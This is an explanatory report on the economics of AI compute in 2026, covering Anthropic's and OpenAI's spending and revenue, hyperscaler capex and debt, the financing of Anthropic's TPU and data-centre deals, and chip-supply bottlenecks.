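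OpenAI used its available compute to attract customers while Anthropic was rationing its own. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, but its revenue run rate rose only about 2.5-fold. By Mills's higher count, revenue kept pace with compute. Either way, having more chips didn't prevent the stall in sales after GPT-6.2 or a large operating loss. Investors had already begun to worry by April, when Axios cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown discipline.

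So far, buying less compute has worked out better financially. Amodei once said that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026), and by August Anthropic had passed OpenAI in revenue with a smaller compute budget. But coding agents also took off that year, and Anthropic had the leading one. With a weaker product, it might have benefited from its caution mainly by having less compute to pay for.

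Anthropic's approach to buying compute is now much more like OpenAI's. In September, Parekh cited reported compute commitments of $517 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. By November, Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic may be able to avoid some of this spending, because about $213.8 billion is under arrangements that it has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. It expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount.

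Anthropic's nearest payments are the hardest to avoid, and EconoTimes reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion a year. It would need about $120 billion to keep those payments at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because some of the payments may cover equipment that lasts several years, but Anthropic's revenue clearly needs to keep growing rapidly.

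Anthropic is also trying to make its revenue more predictable. Kahn reports that the company has been moving business customers to multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with minimum spending in return for lower prices. If demand weakened, these customers would bear part of the loss that Anthropic now bears alone.

### Why a company can profit on each model and still lose money

Amodei explained this to Patel with round numbers. Suppose a company spent $1 billion last year to train a model. This year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it makes a profit of $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion this year to train the next model, so for the year it reports $4 billion of revenue, $11 billion of costs and a loss of $7 billion.

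The losses would end if training costs stopped rising so steeply. Amodei thinks this slowdown must eventually come, because compute has been growing threefold a year and the world economy can't grow nearly that fast. Patel objected that a company can't treat the next model as optional, because if it stopped training, it would soon no longer have the best model and its margins would disappear within months. Some of the $10 billion is therefore a cost of keeping existing customers, and the $2 billion profit on the old model overstates how healthy the business is.

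Amodei also described a company whose spending had levelled off. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for research and half to serve customers, who pay it $150 billion. Leaving aside other costs, its profit is $50 billion, so revenue could fall a third short of the forecast before the profit disappeared.

AI companies probably won't put all of their compute into research, because they need some of it to serve customers, and without customers they couldn't raise money or sign new compute deals. Each extra dollar spent on research also adds less than the one before. Raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's compute gives it only 1.4 times as much research compute, and the company might gain more by serving customers or hiring engineers. A company also can't put all of its compute into serving customers, because without research its models would fall behind and customers would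 leave for better ones.

### Where each dollar of revenue goes

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table shows these figures as spending per dollar of revenue and adds Anthropic's first half of 2026, calculated from the company's filing. The 2026 figures count the whole $2.4 billion cost of serving customers as compute and the remaining $6.5 billion of compute as research, although some of that $6.5 billion goes to running Claude for Anthropic's own staff.

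| | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff and other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $6.78 | $0.33 | $4.44 | $11.56 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $2.68 | $0.72 | $2.53 | $5.92 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $0.91 | $0.60 | $0.64 | $2.16 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.49 | $1.04 |

In every row, revenue exceeds the cost of the compute used to serve customers but is less than total costs. For each dollar of revenue, Z.ai had 67 cents left after paying for that compute and spent more than $11 on everything else.

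Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic are based on press reports from before the filing and understate staff and other costs. Epoch AI's breakdown puts these costs at $2.9 billion, but the compute costs and operating loss in the filing imply over $5 billion. Kahn gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026. That figure probably includes researchers' pay, since it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute expense of $8.945 billion for the period.

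Anthropic spent about 40% of its revenue in early 2026 on research compute, which could lead to better models. The share was more than twice as high in 2025, when investors covered much of the cost, but the amount was smaller. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on research compute in six months of 2026 and $4.1 billion in all of 2025.

Probably only a small part of the 40 cents paid for the final training of released models. Anthropic has not published how it divides its research compute, but if its split matched OpenAI's in 2024 or MiniMax's in 2025, between 4 and 9 cents went to final training runs and most of the rest went to experiments.

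In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that during one week in July, research led by AI systems used about 12% of its research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At those rates, about 5 cents of each dollar of revenue went to the research loop.

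That share may rise. In the August interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed the companies shifting compute from inference to training as AI systems come closer to improving themselves. Each dollar spent on compute would then bring in less revenue in the short run, and investors would have to pay for more of the compute.

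## How investors and lenders pay before the revenue arrives

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft expect their 2026 capex to total $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In June, the generative AI industry was earning revenue at a rate of about $175 billion a year. Some of the capex is unrelated to AI, but most of it pays for data centers that have yet to bring in revenue.

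### Cash from older businesses

Hyperscalers first paid for AI data centers with profits from their existing businesses, such as search advertising, online retail and office software. Free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex, measures how much of that money is left. The table gives amounts in billions of dollars, from Fitzgerald and from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

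| | Planned capex, 2026 | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

In June, Epoch AI projected that capex at the four companies in the table and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Since the release of GPT-4, their capex had grown about 70% a year and their operating cash flow only 23%. In that quarter, the four companies without Oracle had a combined free cash flow of about −$26 billion.

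A single quarter's free cash flow can mislead, because Alphabet had to pay a $5.2 billion European Union fine and Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had $62 billion of free cash flow, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reports a free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for those twelve months, although its operations brought in 29% more cash than the year before. According to FactSet (2026), a financial data company, Microsoft relies more than the others on finance leases. These leases require little cash at signing, so Microsoft's free cash flow makes its position look better than it is.

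All four companies remain profitable, and Meta alone has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But they can no longer fund capex growth at this pace with their own money. The rating agency S&P expects six large data center builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

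### Shareholders and lenders

In June 2026, Alphabet launched an $84.75 billion share sale, the largest ever by a listed company. Of this, $44.75 billion was for general purposes, including AI capex, and $10 billion of that came from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The other $40 billion was for a program that mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves Alphabet more of its own cash to invest. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control.

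Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together raised $255 billion by selling shares and bonds by early June 2026, more than twice their total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). FactSet calculates that new borrowing equaled 9% of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined this borrowing closely in November. It counted more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the amount for all of 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up about 31% of the year's bonds from financially strong companies outside the financial sector, up from less than 6% in 2023. The total excludes private loans, which the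 Fed can't measure well.

Most hyperscalers can carry this debt easily. At four of the five, total debt is no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Oracle is the exception because it has borrowed heavily to build capacity for OpenAI. In July, S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above the ratings that lenders consider speculative.

### Leases and advance orders

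A hyperscaler can also promise to rent a data center that someone else borrows to build. Meta is doing this with Hyperion, a very large site in Louisiana, as 金融界 explains in *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own most of the project, and Meta owns a minority share. The project issued about $27 billion of bonds to pay for construction. Meta will start renting the site in 2029, and its rent will help repay the bondholders.

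The first term of Meta's lease lasts only four years, though Meta can extend the lease to 20. It has disclosed a commitment of about $12.3 billion for the first term, less than half of what the bondholders lent. The bondholders are relying on Meta to renew, or to honor its promise to compensate them for losses if it leaves early. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and records no debt for it.

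The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology companies had signed but that had not yet started. It counted a further $2 trillion or more in guarantees and in take-or-pay contracts like some of Anthropic's. The combined $3 trillion differs from ordinary debt, though news reports often call it hidden debt. The sum counts a dollar due in 2040 the same as a dollar due next year. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the figure from company filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of it. Most of the rest is payment for chips, buildings and energy that the seven companies have yet to receive.

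These commitments still become a burden if demand falls. According to 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026), Oracle has promised $260 billion in rent on leases of 15 to 19 years, and it warns that the leases may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer leaves after five years, Oracle has to find another or pay rent on unused data centers.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip suppliers can help customers raise money by buying shares in them or by offering a backstop, a promise to cover part of a lender's losses if the customer stops paying. Some chip makers also guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure a loan, as 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*. If the lender sells the chips for less than the guaranteed amount, the maker pays the difference.

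Critics call such deals circular. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on the maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company later earns enough from its own customers, the investment works much like ordinary supplier credit. If it doesn't, the chip maker has exchanged its chips for shares worth very little. Outsiders may not be able to tell which outcome is coming while the spending is still growing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

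Investments in customers can also inflate a supplier's profits. Alphabet sells chips and cloud services to Anthropic and owns part of it. Alphabet reported a record $112 billion profit for the second quarter of 2026, but 69% of that came from increases in the value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Those gains gave Alphabet no cash to spend on data centers.

### How Anthropic financed its chips

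In August 2026, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion in debt for the build-out that Anthropic had announced in November 2025. Investors committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. A new company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

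AI XPV Platform exists only for this deal, so lenders can assess one lease and one set of chips without assessing the debts of a larger business. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the amount they have lent roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. The debt has three classes.

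| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, a chip company, gains business when Google deploys more TPUs. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion.

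Suppose Anthropic defaulted while it still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of that, Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would lose money only if the racks were worth less than $1 billion or Broadcom couldn't pay.

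### What the difference in interest rates shows

The B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion of A2 debt, that is $660 million a year before any repayments. A2 lenders have Broadcom's backstop, but they are also repaid before B lenders, so Epoch AI treats 2.75 points as an upper bound on what the backstop is worth to investors.

Even this bound assumes that investors would have lent the other $30 billion without support at 8.5% or less, which the deal doesn't show. Some lenders risked $4.5 billion on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of its chips, but raising almost seven times as much without support might have required a much higher rate. Many insurers and pension funds also limit how much risky debt they hold, whatever the interest rate.

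### The five data centers

Anthropic also needed buildings for the chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing capacity, will lease the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. The project companies borrowed the money before the data centers were built, so lenders were relying on future rent.

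The developer TeraWulf has promised to finish construction at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites. Fluidstack starts paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each building, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or it can make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return for this support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

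The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, compared with 5.75% on the A2 chip debt, although Google is at least as well known to lenders as Broadcom. Google's support for each lease begins only when that lease does, so it doesn't protect lenders if TeraWulf fails to finish a building. Epoch AI suggests that the higher rate reflects this risk of delay and the limits on Google's support. The effect of the support alone can't be measured because Lake Mariner has no comparable debt without it.

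### Illustration 1: the yearly payment on Anthropic's chips

Suppose AI XPV Platform borrows the full $34.5 billion at once and repays it in five equal yearly payments at 6% interest, roughly the average rate across the three classes. Each payment is

34.5 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵) ≈ $8.2 billion.

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the start of 2026, so this one lease would have cost about 90% of its revenue. By the end of October, the run rate had reached about $80 billion, and the lease would cost about 10% of that. The lenders had accepted a deal that made sense only if revenue grew several times over.

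The interest rate has little effect on the yearly payment. If the whole loan carried the B lenders' 8.5% rate, the payment would rise by only 7%, to about $8.8 billion. Most of each payment repays principal, because chips lose value quickly and lenders want their money back within a few years. Broadcom's support probably helped Anthropic more by bringing in enough lenders than by making the debt cheaper.

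### Illustration 2: the income needed to recover $1 trillion

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI equipment that lasts five years, and its owners want a 10% return. By the same formula, they need about $264 billion a year, plus the cost of running the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At those prices, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of data centers, which cost about $24 billion a year to run, so the owners need about $288 billion a year in total.

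Customers have to pay more than this, because the AI companies that rent the equipment also have staff and other costs. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If the whole industry spent the same share, it would need about $500 billion a year from customers, nearly three times the estimated $175 billion for June. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia similarly calculated that customers would need to pay $600 billion to support the infrastructure spending of the time. *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog post from early 2026, compares Cahn's figure with the roughly $50 billion to $100 billion AI was earning when the post was written.

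If the industry's revenue tripled every year, it would grow from $175 billion to $500 billion in about a year. That would take 18 months if revenue doubled every year, and a little over two and a half years if it grew by half. But by then companies will have bought more equipment and will need more revenue to pay for it. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders are likely to reach $1 trillion of capex in 2027. If companies spent that much on equipment every year, by the fifth year they would have five years' worth in service and would need $1.32 trillion of revenue a year, plus enough to cover running costs.

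The amount that chip owners need each year depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. If chips lasted only three years, their owners would need $402 billion a year instead of $264 billion. If they lasted six, their owners would need $230 billion. Hyperscalers assume five or six years, while critics such as the investor Michael Burry argue that the real figure is lower. FactSet's finding that rents and resale prices have held up well even for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago supports the hyperscalers, but FactSet attributes this partly to the current shortage of compute. If that shortage ended, old chips could lose value when their owners most needed the income.

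The target is easier to reach for two other reasons. First, part of any real trillion dollars of spending would go to buildings, which last much longer than chips. About 35% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to data centers, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years. Second, some of the return never appears as AI revenue. Meta uses AI mainly to make its advertising more effective, so the benefit appears in its advertising sales. But estimates of industry revenue can count the same money twice. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI business was earning $37 billion a year, but part of that is probably rent from AI companies, whose own sales are already in the total.

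### Is finance likely to limit compute soon?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute at the leading AI companies. The main evidence is that lenders committed tens of billions of dollars to Anthropic when it was earning very little by comparison. Its revenue has since grown almost ninefold, which gives lenders more reason to trust it. Microsoft's October cut to its 2026 capex forecast supports the same conclusion. The company had cash to spare but lowered the forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

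Executives at three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, seem to disagree. They appeared in sponsored content in The Information headlined "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". All three companies need to raise money, so they have an interest in the subject. But CoreWeave's Nick Robbins also said capital markets would always finance construction for customers with strong credit. Nebius borrowed on the strength of Meta's credit, because Meta had promised to take any chips that Nebius couldn't rent to others. Their experience fits Epoch AI's conclusion fairly well if a company's access to money depends on having a strong backer. Finance may already limit companies without one.

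Backers could run out before lenders do. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment in the same way through 2028. At about $34.5 billion a gigawatt, that would take nearly $700 billion. Lenders might provide this over two years, since they bought about that much AI debt in the first ten months of 2026. But if Broadcom backed every gigawatt on the same terms, its maximum exposure would approach $580 billion. Repayments on older deals would reduce this somewhat, though the later deals will probably still need other backers, or lenders willing to rely on Anthropic and OpenAI alone to repay them.

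Central banks worry more about what would happen if investors changed their minds. In the Fed's autumn survey of 23 banks, investment funds and other market participants, 87% named AI as a prominent risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. The ECB says share prices "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". The Fed compares the build-out with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which AI investment may soon exceed in scale.

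The risks are concentrated because a handful of AI companies rent much of the new capacity, and several of their suppliers are exposed to them in more than one way. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake, and it might have to pay Fluidstack's rent. Such backstops are safest when the backer's finances don't depend on the borrower's. Google and Broadcom can afford one bad deal, but a fall in demand for AI would hurt their own businesses just as several backstops came due.

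According to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*, the Fed thinks large companies might absorb the losses on these deals and protect the rest of the financial system, or they might be far more exposed than their balance sheets suggest. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private lenders and utilities connected with the boom. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warns that this complexity could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

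People who reject the bubble argument usually argue that the strongest companies in this boom have large profits and little debt. Those companies' cloud growth also suggests that demand is real. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud division and 103% at Google's. But some of this demand comes from AI companies spending investors' money, so cloud sales are weaker evidence than payments by businesses that use AI. Anthropic's sales are better evidence because they come mostly from such businesses and now roughly cover its costs.

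Epoch AI and the central banks can both be right, because money was plentiful for well-backed companies in 2026 but could quickly become scarce if investors began to expect less revenue. Epoch AI's case study can't show how lenders would respond to disappointing revenue, since Anthropic's rose sharply soon after they committed their money.

### How expectations move the loop in both directions

Suppose an AI company earns $10 billion a year and investors will finance compute costing up to 60% of the revenue they expect next year. If they expect revenue to triple, the company can spend $18 billion on compute. If they later lower their forecast to 50% growth, its budget halves to $9 billion, even though its customers are still paying the same amount.

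When expected revenue rises, compute can therefore grow well ahead of actual revenue. The extra chips may help a company earn the expected revenue by allowing it to train better models and serve more customers. Wall Street's forecast of AI capex for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Larger orders raise chip suppliers' profits, which gives them more money to invest in their customers. Rising share prices also make it cheaper for these companies to sell new shares.

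The same links can work in reverse. If revenue disappoints, lenders ask for higher rates or more support, and AI companies order fewer chips. Suppliers then earn less and can offer fewer backstops. Chip prices may fall, so lenders recover less from each default and lend more cautiously. With less compute, AI companies may improve their models more slowly, which would further weaken revenue.

Investors became less patient in 2026. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in one day in July after it raised its capex plans and reported its first negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004 (Fortune, 2026). They fell more than 12% in one day in October, partly because its search business grew more slowly (Gerut, 2026). Investors also placed orders for 2.5 times the amount of a recent $25 billion Amazon bond, down from 3.2 times for its bond in March. Falling share prices have made the build-out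 more expensive to finance, but Alphabet and Amazon both still plan to spend more in 2027.

Without outside money, the hyperscalers could still spend what their operations earn. Amazon would have had to spend about a fifth less on capex in the twelve months to September to avoid negative free cash flow. The larger effect would be on growth. If capex at the five hyperscalers could grow only as fast as their operating cash flow had been growing, it would rise about 23% a year instead of 70%. Even 23% might be too optimistic, because some of that cash comes from AI companies that would be short of money themselves. OpenAI would have the most difficulty, since it already depends on outside money and has no older business to support it.

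If investors stopped financing new sites, compute would keep growing at first. Companies would have to honor many of their existing contracts, and builders would finish data centers that lenders had already paid for. The chips in those buildings would probably rent for less, so an AI company with steady revenue could keep adding compute for some time.

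## How money becomes working chips, and what limits it

Money for compute usually passes through several companies before it produces a working chip. An AI company signs a contract with a cloud provider, which buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD. The designer pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the processors, which TSMC combines with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. The chips then go to a data center, which has to be built and supplied with power. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow, as Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

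### From order to operation

TSMC etches the processor's circuits onto silicon wafers in a fabrication plant, or fab, and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC packages the dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. The parts sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them.

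The owner then has to install the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that this took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. If every supplier had spare capacity and a building with power were ready, an order could become working compute in roughly half a year.

When suppliers have no spare capacity, someone has to build more, which takes far longer. Most of the building times below come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The range for new fabs also draws on *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The figure for gigawatt data centers comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

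| Step | If capacity exists | If someone has to build it |
|---|---|---|
| Making processors | about 16 weeks before shipment | about 2 years to upgrade a fab, 2 to 5 years for a new one |
| Packaging them with memory | about 8 weeks before shipment | varies; TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025 |
| Installing them in a data center | weeks to 3 months | 1 to 2 years for a large site, about 2 years for one gigawatt |
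| Supplying power | depends on the local grid | 2 to 3 years for a very large power plant |

Chip design starts earlier still, but buyers don't have to wait for it, since they order chips that designers have already finished.

Data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from breaking ground to one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The one-year figure is a projection for Colossus 2, a Memphis site now owned by SpaceX. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows about 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

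Buildings and power plants take longer to build than chips, so companies pay for them years ahead. In early 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that a big part of Google's planned capex for the year was deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, and that another part was for data centers that would open in 2027. A year's capex is therefore a poor guide to how much compute starts running that year.

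### The scarcest step

In 2024 and 2025, companies expanding their compute were most often short of power, according to CNAS. In 2026, they were more often short of chips. Some companies noticed the change earlier than others, depending on what they had already secured. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. A power shortage can also cause a later chip shortage, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

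The scarcest part in chip production has changed about once a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory became the scarcest part. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of both packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. They could get more processors by outbidding phone makers for space in TSMC's fabs, but there were almost no other buyers left to outbid for memory.

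By 2026, processors were scarce too. TSMC had been running its 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, at or above planned capacity since late 2025, partly by postponing maintenance. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. In October, he said the gap was still large and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

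Memory may stay scarce for longer, since SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has an incentive to predict a long shortage, because the prediction can persuade customers to sign early. But many customers evidently believe the forecast, as long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, 2026, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*).

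Chip makers were slow to expand because a fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and its owner bears the loss if demand has gone by the time it opens. Amodei gave much the same reason for not ordering compute to match his whole forecast. Memory makers have repeatedly taken such losses, and their industry has shrunk from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones now, as CNAS recounts. TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. Their caution in those years is a major cause of the shortage in 2026.

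AI companies' money can reduce this caution if customers take on some of the risk. Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, and Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main limit on AI compute by 2030.

TSMC is expanding quickly. It plans 13 new plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, and its capital spending for 2026 is a record $60 billion to $64 billion (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its second fab in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced fab in Tainan in the first half of 2028, so neither can supply AI companies that need chips today.

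Until such plants open, extra money mostly raises prices. Dylan Patel estimates that an Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run if it lasts five years. In early 2026, he had seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three years, although Nvidia had two newer generations on sale or on the way. Rental prices across the industry rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. During a shortage, the revenue loop still moves chips to the companies willing to pay most, but each dollar buys less compute.

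### How fast world compute is growing

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI, which published the estimate in October 2026, sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024. These signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers in volume.

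This figure measures new chips. The total stock tends to grow at about the same rate because most of the world's AI compute is less than two years old. It grew 2.6 times in the year to November's estimate. Both figures count chips that suppliers have delivered, some of which have not yet been installed.

More spending and better chips both contribute to this growth. Since 2023, the price-performance of AI chips has grown about 49% a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. The rest of the increase has to come from spending:

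2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68.

Spending on chips must therefore have grown about 68% a year, close to the 70% growth in hyperscalers' capex. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for a little over half of the growth in compute, and price-performance accounts for the rest.

The split is approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods and measure performance slightly differently. Epoch AI's 90% range for price-performance growth, 36% to 66% a year, implies that spending grew between 51% and 84% a year. The balance also changes from year to year. In Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on chips grew about 2.5 times between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024, while performance per dollar rose 44%. Over the following year, spending grew 56%, from $38.5 billion to $60.1 billion a quarter, while performance per dollar rose about 80% as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

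Compute growth is uneven because it depends on new generations of chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because more of the chips were powerful new models. The third-quarter shipments equal about a tenth of all the AI compute that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025.

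Peak operations also understate how useful the newest chips are for some work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that total compute grew 2.6 times.

### How the leading companies outgrow the world

A company can increase its compute faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the total. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing this and could continue for only a few more years.

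Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were operating. The table compares that total with Epoch AI's estimate, made in September 2026, of the compute that five leading developers were using.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
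| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business but has not said how much DeepMind uses. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were operating, and the five developers used half of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 15 to 20% of the total.

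Other organizations use the rest for smaller language models, image generators, biology and robotics, and for choosing which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic can rent some of this compute by outbidding its current users. In the spring, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which increased Anthropic's compute but not the world's total.

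Epoch AI's illustration starts with the two companies at a 20% share. Their compute grows four times a year and the world's grows three times, so their share is multiplied by 4/3 every year:

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |

The two companies' share of all compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. A few months later, they would need more compute than exists.

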